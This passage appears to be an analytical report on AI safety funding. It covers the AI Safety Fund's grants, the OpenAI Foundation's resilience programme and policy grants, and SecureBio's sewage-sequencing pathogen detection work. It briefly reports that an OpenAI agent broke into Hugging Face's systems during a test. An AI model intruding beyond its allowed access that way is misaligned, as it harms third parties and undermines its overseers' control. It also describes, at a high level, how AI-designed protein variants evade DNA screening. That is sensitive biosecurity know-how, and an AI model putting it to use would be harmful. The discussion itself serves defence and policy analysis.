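Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they had set up that year. The other donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Together, the companies and the other donors promised over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* linked the fund to a pledge the companies had made at the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. That pledge helps explain why the fund focused mainly on new tests of models and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do something harmful).

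The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund's size at $12 million. It names the donors but not how much each gave, so the companies' share is unknown.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The fund explained the choice of the Forum in a notice on its former website, which survives in an unofficial copy, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research to new safety priorities.

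The handover removed an intermediary between the researchers and the companies whose models they study. The Forum's board has six members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta are not among the fund's listed donors. Before the handover, the fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not rule out a grant. That promise was easier to believe when a separate organisation managed the fund.

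### Three calls on named topics

In its first round, the fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients it had approached itself. It announced the round in April 2024, in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. For the second round, it held competitions on subjects it had chosen. Calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity opened on 18 November 2024, and a call on AI agents and synthetic content opened on 16 December. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $600,000 under the first two calls, or $500,000 under the third.

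The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (request for proposals, 2024) suggested six topics. Four were about measuring danger, such as whether a model could help someone hide the purpose of biological weapons work from the laboratories doing parts of it. The other two were about safeguards inside models: making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and stopping people from removing the protections from models they can download. None of the six was about detecting a biological threat in the world, so Caltech's project must have come in under the fund's general invitation to propose other relevant topics.

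The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity went a little further beyond the model itself. Besides tests of whether AI could find and exploit software weaknesses, it requested work with psychologists on scams and forecasts of how AI would change the number and cost of attacks. It also requested uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on agents included ways to verify an agent's identity and tests of whether watermarks and other labels on AI-made media withstand attempts to remove or forge them.

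Calls for proposals on named topics let a funder send each proposal to specialists, but they also make the funder less likely to learn that it has missed an important topic. The AI Safety Fund also required every project to be directly applicable to frontier models. A study of how long a hospital could work without its computers would probably have been ineligible, even though the answer would matter in an AI-assisted attack.

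Proposals were due in January 2025, and the Forum awarded the grants about ten months later, in November. Meridian's closure probably explains part of the delay. The closure also leaves some doubt about who chose the winners, because Meridian had the proposals for months before it announced it was closing. The delay matters less for tests that researchers can rerun on newer models than for experiments with human volunteers, who may have practised on tools that are out of date by the time the results appear.

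### The 11 grants

The fund received over 100 proposals and chose 11, a success rate of at most about 11%, compared with under 7% in the UK's systemic competition. The grantees share more than $5.2 million, or about $470,000 each on average. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists only their names and project titles, so the classification below is based on those titles.

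| Recipient | Subject | What the project mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Tasks by AI agents that could enable large-scale harm | Measures AI |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks | Measures AI |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Measures AI |
| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Measures AI |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks of agents that operate computers | Measures AI |
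| Nemesys Insights | "ICS" (probably industrial control systems): a benchmark and an uplift study | Measures AI, and people who use it |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | Measures AI |
| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work with and without AI tools | Measures people who use AI |
| Caltech | Detection of protein-based biological threats | Builds a defence |
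| Apollo Research | Monitoring of AI agents | Builds a defence |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Builds a defence |

A measurement can show a company or government that a danger has arrived, but it reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas a defence can reduce harm directly if people adopt it. Two of the three defences here are ways to oversee AI agents, so they are close to model safety.

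Synthetic content has almost disappeared. The Forum lists it among the risks that the second round addresses, but none of the 11 titles mentions images, sound, video or watermarks. The titles also don't mention scams or forecasts, which were part of the cybersecurity call.

### Proteins that screening may miss

Caltech's project, BioSentinel, will use AI to detect what its title calls "protein mimetic biothreats". These are probably proteins that act like a known toxin or part of a germ without closely resembling it in sequence.

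Companies that make DNA to order already screen their orders. The article *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that the usual method compares each order with a database and flags it if the best match is a known sequence of concern. But a protein's effect depends largely on the shape it folds into, and different sequences can fold into similar shapes, so a harmful protein with an unfamiliar sequence may pass the screening.

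Wittmann and colleagues tested this weakness by giving screening software AI-generated variants of hazardous proteins. According to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, variants of certain proteins got past at least one screening system in every case. The researchers then wrote a patch that caught 97% of such variants, but someone with design software can produce a great many variants and needs only one to get through.

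A protein variant that escapes screening software would still have to function to be used as a weapon. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested harmless stand-ins for dangerous proteins and concluded that AI design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped screening. I expect this finding to become outdated quickly.

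Screening also produces false alarms. According to the same article on red teaming, an average of 34% of results from BLAST, a standard tool for comparing sequences, wrongly flagged a similarity to pathogens or toxins. Someone has to check each of these by hand while a legitimate laboratory waits. BioSentinel would be an advance if it caught the variants that patched software misses without producing more false alarms.

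If Caltech published a good detector, any DNA company could use it for free, but an attacker could also use it to check a design before ordering. The fund prefers open-source results but accepts limits where openness could cause harm. Searches found no published results by early December 2026, which is not surprising for a grant awarded 13 months earlier.

### Security staff with and without AI

Morgan State University, in Baltimore, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The results could help a hospital or a local council with two security staff decide whether an AI tool is worth the money, though the project does not build any defences itself.

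If people with a chatbot do better than people with no help, a search engine might have helped them just as much. The fund therefore asked for comparisons with other help, such as internet access, ordinary software or expert coaching. It also asked for participants who resemble the people who do such work.

Searches found no published results from Morgan State either. Two studies that the fund didn't pay for suggest what it might learn. In the first, security analysts investigated two alerts, some using an AI product and others working by hand. IT Brief UK reported that the analysts with AI were 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second, and 22% and 29% more accurate. These gains are large, but Dropzone AI owns the product, released the study with the Cloud Security Alliance, and used it to argue that AI is now essential.

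The second study was conducted by researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who have no such product to sell. They followed 45 analysts at the security company eSentire for ten months. SecurityBrief UK reported that the analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly about routine tasks such as interpreting an alert. That averages roughly 70 questions per analyst, or fewer than two a week. CSIRO found that the analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions.

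So a tool may save a lot of time in an experiment but much less on an ordinary shift, because staff seldom use it. Analysts probably use today's tools more than they used ChatGPT-4. Even so, Morgan State's results would be more useful if, besides speed, they covered how often people chose to use the AI and how often they noticed its mistakes.

### What the Forum reports as results

The Frontier Model Forum has publicised two finished projects, both benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), which it described in *Latest from the FMF* in June 2025.

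SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus experiments, with original photographs and microscope images. It tests whether a model can help when an experiment goes wrong, a skill that is harder to learn from a textbook than the underlying facts. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it.

Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and organised them by the steps an attacker would have to take, so developers can see which ones a model would help with most. The Forum held back the prompts for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. Six months later, its annual report still described them as forthcoming.

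The annual report describes only these two results, although the first round alone had 12 recipients. The Forum reports that the tests exist and who can use the first one. It gives no example of a company delaying a model or tightening its safeguards because of a score, which would be a stronger sign of success. SecureBio and Nemesys both won grants again in the second round.

The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio also paid for a laboratory study outside the fund. Novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. Unlike the two benchmarks, the study could show whether a model that answers questions well also makes a beginner better at laboratory work.

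### What the design gains and leaves out

Each AI company benefits from a good test of dangerous abilities, but none has much reason to pay for one that its competitors can use for free. A shared fund solves this problem, and companies may also trust a jointly financed test more than one that a single rival commissioned.

The Forum's closeness to the companies could make the research more relevant. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. A fund manager who sees some of that information can direct grants to problems that outsiders don't know about.

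Grantees are less certain to gain better access to models. The cybersecurity and agents calls were for work on frontier models and "their deployed versions", which researchers can mostly use already, and none of the three calls included a commitment to provide access to unreleased models. Grantees may get help with access informally, but the published terms don't include it.

The fund leaves out most of what AISI meant by systemic safety. It has no call for research on jobs, schools, courts, or how the public gets reliable news. Gina Neff's work with British trade unions, for instance, would not obviously have fit any of the three competitions. Humanity AI, a group of foundations, covers some of these topics with grants for investigative journalism and guidance to institutions, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

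A narrow focus is defensible with $12 million, since a few good tests are probably worth more than a small grant for every social problem. But only a small part of the fund counts as spending on resilience. In the second round, only Caltech's grant and perhaps Morgan State's qualify.

The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million before running costs. The remainder may be smaller, because the Frontier Model Forum's director wrote that the Forum had allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. The Forum says on its *AI Safety Fund* page that it will spend the rest on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research. The news list on its website showed no further grants or calls by September 2026.

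## The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion for medical research and AI resilience. That is about 2,000 times the size of the whole AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helps fund, but outsiders know much less about where the foundation's money goes. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. By early December, searches had found only one named resilience grant, the $17.2 million for faster outbreak detection that SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes.

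### A charity with one large asset

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a for-profit business in 2019. The nonprofit then did little for years. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, and in 2024 it gave away $7.6 million.

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with regulators on how its charity and its business would be structured. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received a stake of about a quarter, which OpenAI valued at $130 billion at the time.

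The foundation's endowment is its stake in OpenAI, so it gets richer whenever the company's value rises. Most large foundations spread their money over many investments. The boards of the foundation and the company are nearly identical, and Bret Taylor chairs both. One exception is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the foundation's board in September 2026, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

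So much the same people oversee what OpenAI sells and what its charity spends on protecting society from AI.

### From pledge to payment

The foundation announced the $25 billion pledge in October 2025 and gave no timetable. Five months later Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That sum covers life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, so only part of it counts towards the $25 billion. The announcements since then are at different stages:

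| Date | Amount | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Medical research and AI resilience | Pledged, no timetable |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | All programmes, over one year | Planned |
| April 2026 | $100 million | Life sciences | Grants announced |
| May 2026 | $250 million | Jobs and the economy | Committed |
| June 2026 | Over $130 million | AI resilience | Being finalised |
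| September 2026 | Over $125 million | Public data for medical research | Grants announced |
| October 2026 | $50 million | Community groups | Recipients chosen |

In August the OpenAI Foundation said it was "well on [its] way" to the $1 billion but gave no amount. By early December, almost four months before the deadline, it had approved at least $1 billion and paid out several hundred million. It had therefore met its target if Taylor's promise to "invest" $1 billion referred to approvals, but not if it referred to payments.

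Neither December figure shows how much went to resilience, and no separate total for resilience payments has been found. The $130 million from June would be about 13% of the $1 billion.

Even if all of the foundation's $1 billion a year counted towards the larger pledge of $25 billion, fulfilling it would take 25 years. It would take longer at this rate because spending on jobs and community groups doesn't count, but the foundation presumably plans to speed up. For now, it may be shorter of staff than of money. The August notice advertised more than 20 posts, including a head of grant operations and a chief of staff for AI Resilience.

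A lack of staff might also explain why there is no full list of resilience grants. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who moved to the foundation to run the programme, wrote in June that it would share the $130 million in grants publicly "soon". On 1 October the AI Resilience entry on the foundation's home page still linked to his June essay. On 23 November none of the ten headlines on the foundation's Danish-language site announced resilience grants.

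The life sciences programme has been more open. It announced its grants for public data in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), which names some recipients and describes their projects. One recipient, OpenADMET, will publish data on how the body absorbs small molecules, so that researchers can test how well AI predicts absorption.

Security concerns could justify some secrecy about biological and cyber defences, but they would be a poor reason to withhold the names of people who study how teenagers use chatbots.

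### The argument from fire and electricity

Zaremba justifies the programme by comparing AI with earlier "general purpose technologies", economists' term for inventions such as the printing press and electricity that change the whole of society. He argues that each spread fast and did real damage while institutions rushed to catch up. Fire, for example, kept people warm but also burned down their cities, until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes.

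Electricity was also dangerous at first. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began to light Manhattan in 1882, faulty wiring started fires and killed workers and passers-by, and some cities debated whether to give electricity up. Engineers added insulation and circuit breakers, Underwriters Laboratories tested products, the National Electrical Code set standards, and public investment brought power to places the market had ignored. Zaremba concludes that no such technology "ever made itself safe" and that AI needs the same layers of protection. Fire safety took millennia and electrical safety took decades, but he thinks society has only years to make AI safe.

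The history supports his main point that much of the protection has to come from outside the companies that sell the technology. It also shows that a charity can provide little of that protection. Taxes pay for most hydrants and fire departments, and building codes work because builders must obey them. A foundation can fund a laboratory that tests products or the research behind a code, but somebody else has to make and enforce the rules.

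Electrical safety also grew out of many small accidents. A faulty cable might kill one worker, and engineers could then examine it and change the design. With an engineered pandemic, there would be no small accidents to learn from. That is a good reason to prepare in advance, as Zaremba wants, but it also means the preparations may go untested until they are needed.

Underwriters Laboratories is an awkward example for the foundation. Insurers supported the laboratory in its early years, and they gained from finding dangerous products because they lost money when buildings burned. The OpenAI Foundation wants independent bodies to test OpenAI's products, but its wealth depends on OpenAI's sales.

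Zaremba's second historical model is the campaign against smallpox. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* that Zaremba is using *House on Fire*, the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir of the campaign, as a guidebook for the programme. The campaign relied heavily on finding outbreaks quickly and vaccinating the people around each case, which fits the foundation's interest in early detection. But AI resilience has no equivalent of the campaign's working vaccine or its single target of zero cases.

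### Four areas and one rule

Zaremba says he and his colleagues chose areas "at the intersection of large, near-term risks and immediate impact". The four areas are biological threats, cyber defence, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. In March, Taylor had listed all of these except cyber defence. The foundation had added it by June, probably because AI models were getting much better at finding weaknesses in software.

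In biology, the foundation gives priority to measures that work whichever germ is spreading. An air filter, for example, removes newly designed viruses as well as flu viruses, while a vaccine usually has to match its target. Zaremba wants to detect new outbreaks sooner, improve protective equipment, air cleaning and medicines, and make it harder for attackers to get expertise, equipment and materials. Taylor had said the work, like that of Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, would cover natural outbreaks as well as those involving AI.

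The cybersecurity funding is mainly for organisations that can't afford good defences. Large companies can buy AI tools to find and repair their weaknesses, but Zaremba expects poorer organisations to struggle to do so in time. He also wants to prepare for new security problems that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) might bring.

OpenAI, the company, offers similar organisations its $1 billion Daybreak package. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort*, reports that the package starts with American water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The article also reports that the company had faced more scrutiny since its AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

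In model safety, Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and more alignment research. He accepts that AI companies already invest heavily in this work, but thinks more people outside them need to work on the problem. OpenAI, the company, also supports outside alignment research through the UK's Alignment Project, which it says it chose partly because experts had already reviewed many of the proposals.

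The foundation's work on young people starts with independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and friendships. Parents and schools have little evidence on these effects as they decide when children should use AI. The foundation wants the research to inform those decisions and, later, safety standards for any company's products. OpenAI has a direct interest in the results. Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or gave them harmful delusions, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. In December 2025, the company itself offered $2 million for research on AI and mental health, mostly to nonprofits.

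### What the rule leaves out

The rule is less strict than it sounds, because Zaremba doesn't say how he measured the size of a risk or how soon a grant must have an effect. The four areas also meet it to different degrees. An engineered pandemic would clearly be a large risk. AI's effects on children are certainly near-term, but nobody yet knows how large the harm is, which is why the foundation wants to pay for studies. Part of the model safety work concerns systems more intelligent than people, and whether that counts as near-term depends on forecasts of when such systems will be built.

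The foundation's initial list leaves out other subjects that might qualify just as well, such as the use of AI in courts, professionals' reliance on chatbots, and AI-made falsehoods after riots and attacks. The Turing team found that these falsehoods already spread. A better way for police to answer rumours could help at the next riot. Zaremba says the programme will expand to other areas over time.

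AI's effect on jobs is the largest subject outside the programme, and the foundation funds work on it separately. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million, nearly twice the value of the resilience grants that the foundation was finalising about a week later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* lists three strands: independent measurement and forecasts of AI's economic effects, help for workers and communities facing disruption, and ideas for sharing the gains widely.

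### Grants by invitation

The foundation does not appear to have published an open call for its resilience grants. Outsiders know little about how it chooses recipients, and most of what they know comes from SecureBio's grant. The foundation may have chosen other recipients differently.

That grant grew out of a conversation in May 2025 between a member of SecureBio and Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit later introduced the SecureBio member to Zaremba, and both Shavit and Zaremba moved to the foundation. The talks continued there, along with the foundation's checks on SecureBio, and in April 2026 SecureBio was still waiting for an answer. By comparison, the British government had planned for projects to start less than four months after its systemic safety competition opened.

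The comparison is a little unfair, since the foundation did not announce a head of resilience until March 2026 and the grant is larger than the whole AI Safety Fund. A funder should take longer over $17.2 million than over £200,000. Long talks also let the funder find out what is holding a project back, which a short application form might not reveal.

Funding by invitation works much better for outbreak detection, which few teams can do, than for research on young people. Hundreds of psychology and education departments could do useful research on children and chatbots, but most of them don't know anybody at OpenAI. An open competition would give them a chance at funding.

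### The People-First AI Fund

The foundation has run open competitions, the largest of which so far is the People-First AI Fund. It launched the fund in September 2025 after an advisory commission recommended more support for communities. In the first year, American nonprofits with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million could apply. According to The Hill, outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions.

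The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that 208 of nearly 3,000 applicants (about 7%) shared $40.5 million, an average of about $195,000 each. The 163 groups chosen in 2026 received more, about $307,000 each on average.

The recipients are very different from the researchers on the British and Canadian lists. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, a tenth of its budget for the year. It planned to look into an app that would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the right moment in the music. Among the 2026 grantees, the Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable, and JustFix in New York is exploring tools to help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction.

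Most of this is adoption of AI. The groups want to do their existing work better or with less paperwork, and projects such as a searchable jazz archive don't address risks from AI. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't describe the fund as part of its resilience programme, so the recipients shouldn't be faulted for not working on resilience, and the fund's $100 million over two years shouldn't be counted as spending on resilience research.

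Local journalism is the most likely exception. Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to make Hawaii's legislative records easier to search, and the Colorado News Collaborative is coordinating a statewide AI learning network. A trusted newsroom may make a town more resilient in the ordinary sense, because residents can check with it when somebody spreads a fake video. But the grants are unrestricted and the fund isn't set up to measure this effect, so they won't show whether it happens.

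The foundation also awarded $9.5 million of the fund's first $50 million outside the open call, to organisations whose work is even less related to resilience research. They include Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for approved drugs.

In October 2026 the foundation announced another open call, this time with the Rockefeller Foundation, to help cities use AI in public services. The $50 million partnership is also mainly about AI adoption.

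### The company's 14 policy grants

OpenAI's policy grants are closer to research but very small. In April 2026 the company published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals for governments, and invited others to test, challenge and build on them. More than 400 people and organisations responded. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) named 14 winners, who share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Each winner receives an average of about $71,000 in cash for six months' work, with results due in 2027.

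OpenAI lists nine of the projects under economic opportunity and five under resilience:

| Recipient | Project | Does it study a risk from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | Warning signs and response plans for AI that improves itself without control | Yes |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Sharing information across borders about AI and biological risks | Yes |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Training national security staff in the safety of advanced AI | Partly; mostly training |
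| Nanyang Technological University | AI agents that simulate how households respond to government policies | No; mainly a use of AI |
| Yonsei University | AI methods for judging how well South Korea's parliament oversees government | No; mainly a use of AI |

The first project is a good example of resilience research. If an AI system began to rewrite itself in ways its developers couldn't control, one company's engineers might see the signs while other companies and governments knew nothing. The institute will define those signs and classify incidents so that laboratories can describe them in the same terms. It will also set out who should call whom at each level of alarm, and it can do all of this without access to a secret model.

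According to OpenAI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative will first check whether information about biosecurity threats from AI can legally be shared internationally, and then design a basic system for sharing it. This is more modest than Scientific American's report that the grant would fund the international system itself, but it is about as much as a grant of this size could pay for.

If all 14 recipients got equal amounts, the five resilience projects together would have about $357,000 in cash, less than the average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round.

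Some relevant work appears under OpenAI headings that don't suggest its relevance. Under economic opportunity, a hospital in São Paulo will test a prototype for organising patients' records before anyone uses it in real care, and will check whether it helps identify symptoms that need a doctor's attention. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will plan for low, moderate and high disruption to jobs and link each level to signs that officials can watch for. Both projects fit the British idea of systemic safety better than the simulation of households does.

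Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum, which makes it less likely that OpenAI simply picked its allies, but the company still set the questions. Two of the projects study a "Right to AI", and another compares how American states can build more power stations and transmission lines as data centres need more electricity. OpenAI would gain if governments acted on either idea. The researchers are free to reject these ideas, and it will be worth checking how many do when the results come out in 2027.

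### Doubts about independence

Some critics focus on OpenAI's business rather than the Foundation's grants. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that whether its products serve humanity matters just as much. Elon Musk, an early donor, went further in a lawsuit, accusing chief executive Sam Altman and others of betraying the charity's mission for profit.

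Mittendorf's point matters especially for resilience because the foundation controls OpenAI and could in principle reduce a risk by making the company delay a model or strengthen its safeguards. No other charity in this field has that power over a leading AI developer. A grant for better outbreak detection is useful, but the board can also influence the danger at its source.

Others doubt that people with ties to OpenAI can judge it fairly. In a reply to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a fellow safety researcher wrote that such ties had led people in the field, including both of them, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The researcher thought that AI companies had captured much of the safety field and that people who joined these companies stopped speaking honestly about them. This is one person's view, though that person admits to the same fault.

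The foundation first answered the general charge in its August recruitment notice, which said that it was a separate corporation from the company and "operates independently". In September, when it appointed Christiano, it instead stressed its control over the company, the year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. It called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions.

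Both answers are true but incomplete. The charity controls the company, so OpenAI's managers have no formal right to veto a grant. But this doesn't protect grantees from the charity's directors, nearly all of whom are also responsible for the company. Suppose a university asked for $5 million to study whether ChatGPT makes lonely teenagers lonelier. The directors who oversee the grants would know that a bad result could drive away the company's customers and help the people suing it.

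Christiano's appointment helps, since he has no vote on the company's board and knows the technical problems well. But he is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the appointment means he will stay out of its work on OpenAI and all of its model evaluations.

The foundation could do more to reassure people by publishing every resilience grant with its terms and letting outsiders choose the projects that study OpenAI's own products. SecureBio says its grant does not limit what it can publish, including about OpenAI's models, and the foundation could make that a standard condition of its grants.

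The foundation could also consult more widely about its priorities. The advisory commission, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, recommended that OpenAI talk extensively with communities about how AI affects them when shaping its grants. The People-First AI Fund reflects that advice, and the foundation says it used communities' feedback to choose the fund's subjects for 2026. Zaremba's essay describes no such consultation about the four resilience areas, although parents, teachers and the staff of small water companies would probably have had views on at least two of them.

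## One grant in detail, faster detection of unknown pathogens

In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio, an American non-profit, $17.2 million to detect new pathogens faster. SecureBio takes about fourteen days to turn a sewage sample into a result that somebody could act on, and plans to cut this to three days within a year. If infections were doubling every three days, an alert eleven days earlier would come when about one-thirteenth as many people had caught the disease.

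SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. The grant therefore raises three concerns. SecureBio may become less willing to criticise OpenAI, and OpenAI may relax its own safeguards because of the new defences or cite them to answer its critics. SecureBio has kept publishing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is fairly good evidence that the money hasn't silenced it. The other two concerns are supported mostly by argument rather than evidence.

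### How sequencing can find a pathogen that is on no list

Most disease tests detect one known pathogen. A PCR test for Covid-19 copies a short stretch of the virus's genetic code, so a sample containing only another virus comes back negative. Health agencies can monitor many diseases this way, but someone might design a new virus that none of their tests detect.

Doctors would usually notice a new disease when patients fell ill. A pathogen is hardest to detect when people pass it on long before they have serious symptoms, as with HIV. Jeff Kaufman, who leads SecureBio's Detection team, calls the spread of such a pathogen a "stealth pandemic". In his talk *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens*, he says we probably wouldn't know if one were happening now. The idea of an early-warning system predates the project. In *Transcript* (2026), Kaufman recalls that a detection centre came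 first on a list of proposed biosecurity projects he read before joining.

Metagenomic sequencing needs no list because it reads the genetic material of everything in a sample. It works roughly like this:

1. Staff collect wastewater, or take nasal swabs from many people and pool them.
2. The laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA and enriches the sample for viruses, since most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria.
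3. Staff prepare a "library", a set of short fragments with tags that let a sequencing machine handle them.
4. The machine reads the code from both ends of each fragment. The two readings together are a read pair.
5. Software compares the read pairs with databases of known organisms and flags suspicious ones, which an AI system then helps to analyse.

Deciding what counts as suspicious is the difficult part, because sewage is full of harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued. A read pair that matches a known virus at one end and something unrelated at the other suggests that somebody engineered the sequence by joining the two. SecureBio's work on detection software also emphasises growth as a warning sign. A sequence that was absent last month and now doubles every few days in several cities deserves attention even if nobody can identify it.

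Both clues have weaknesses. Viruses exchange genes naturally, and laboratory processing can join unrelated fragments by accident, so odd combinations will cause some false alarms. Growth shows up only after several samples, which delays the alert.

Wastewater and swabs also complement each other. Wastewater from one treatment plant can cover hundreds of thousands of people, including those who feel well, but it dilutes the material from their noses. Respiratory viruses make up a much larger share of a pool of swabs, but the pool covers only the people who agreed to be swabbed.

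### What the money buys

SecureBio expects most of the time savings to come from better organisation rather than new science. It will improve sample transport, automate library preparation so that it can process several libraries at once, and use large amounts of computing power in short bursts.

The grant will also pay for more sequencing, up to an average of 80 billion read pairs a week. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but it has processed far fewer because flow cells (the glass slides on which the machine reads DNA) and other supplies are expensive. At 80 samples a week, the target is about a billion read pairs per sample. The number has to be large because a new virus would be rare at first. If one read pair in 500 million came from the virus, a billion read pairs would include only about two from it.

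SecureBio will start collecting nasal swabs in three more cities and test how sensitive the whole system is. Viruses differ in size, in their outer coats and in whether they carry DNA or RNA, so a method that recovers one kind well may lose another. SecureBio's staff and outside consultants will also look for ways an attacker could get a pathogen past the software.

The volume target mainly requires SecureBio to buy supplies. The three-day target is a better test of the project, because one slow courier or a queue for the sequencing machine could cause SecureBio to miss it. The sensitivity tests may matter even more, since a fast system that missed a whole class of viruses would falsely reassure people.

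The grant is more than twice the $7.4 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave in two earlier awards, but it won't pay for a system that could protect a country. The think tank IFP has proposed that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on such a system. SecureBio describes its year of work as a demonstration, which would show governments and philanthropists what a full system would cost and deliver.

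Kaufman estimates that refusing OpenAI's money would have delayed the work by about six months. If he is right, the grant only sped up the work by that much, which is worth much less than the whole project but could still matter a great deal if an attack came soon. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because it depends on what other funders would have done.

### What eleven days are worth

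Suppose 1,000 people are infected on the day SecureBio takes a sample, and the sample contains enough of the virus to raise an alarm. The table shows how many people would be infected by the time the result arrived.

| Infections double every | Infected after 3 days | Infected after 14 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2,000 | About 25,000 | About 13 times |
| 7 days | About 1,350 | 4,000 | About 3 times |

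The difference comes from the number of doublings in eleven days. Doubling every three days gives about 3.7 doublings (11 ÷ 3), which is a factor of about 13 (2^3.7). Doubling every seven days gives about 1.6 doublings, which is a factor of about 3.

This is only an illustration. Real outbreaks don't double at a constant rate, and the calculation leaves out the time the virus needs to become common enough for the system to detect it. More sequencing would shorten that wait. If the software needs a fixed number of read pairs from a virus, twice as much sequencing should detect it when it is half as common, one doubling sooner. To gain eleven days this way, SecureBio would need about 13 times as many read pairs for the faster virus but only 3 times as many for the slower one.

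The three-day target helps most against pathogens that spread fast. Against a stealth pandemic that doubled only every three months, an alert eleven days earlier would leave about 8% fewer people infected, and the extra sequencing would probably help more than the earlier alert. The system would be most useful against a pathogen that spreads quickly and makes people ill late.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. If officials spent eleven days arguing about a sequence that nobody recognised, they would lose everything the grant had gained. Ghani argues in *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness* that countries need to connect their tools for detection, assessment and response so they can use them quickly. Her example is an international effort to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even in those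 100 days, infections that doubled every seven days unchecked would grow about 20,000-fold, so the first response would have to rely on isolation, masks and clean air.

In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) treat detection as one of four layers of defence, along with delaying an attack, withstanding it and combating it.

### Will SecureBio go easier on OpenAI?

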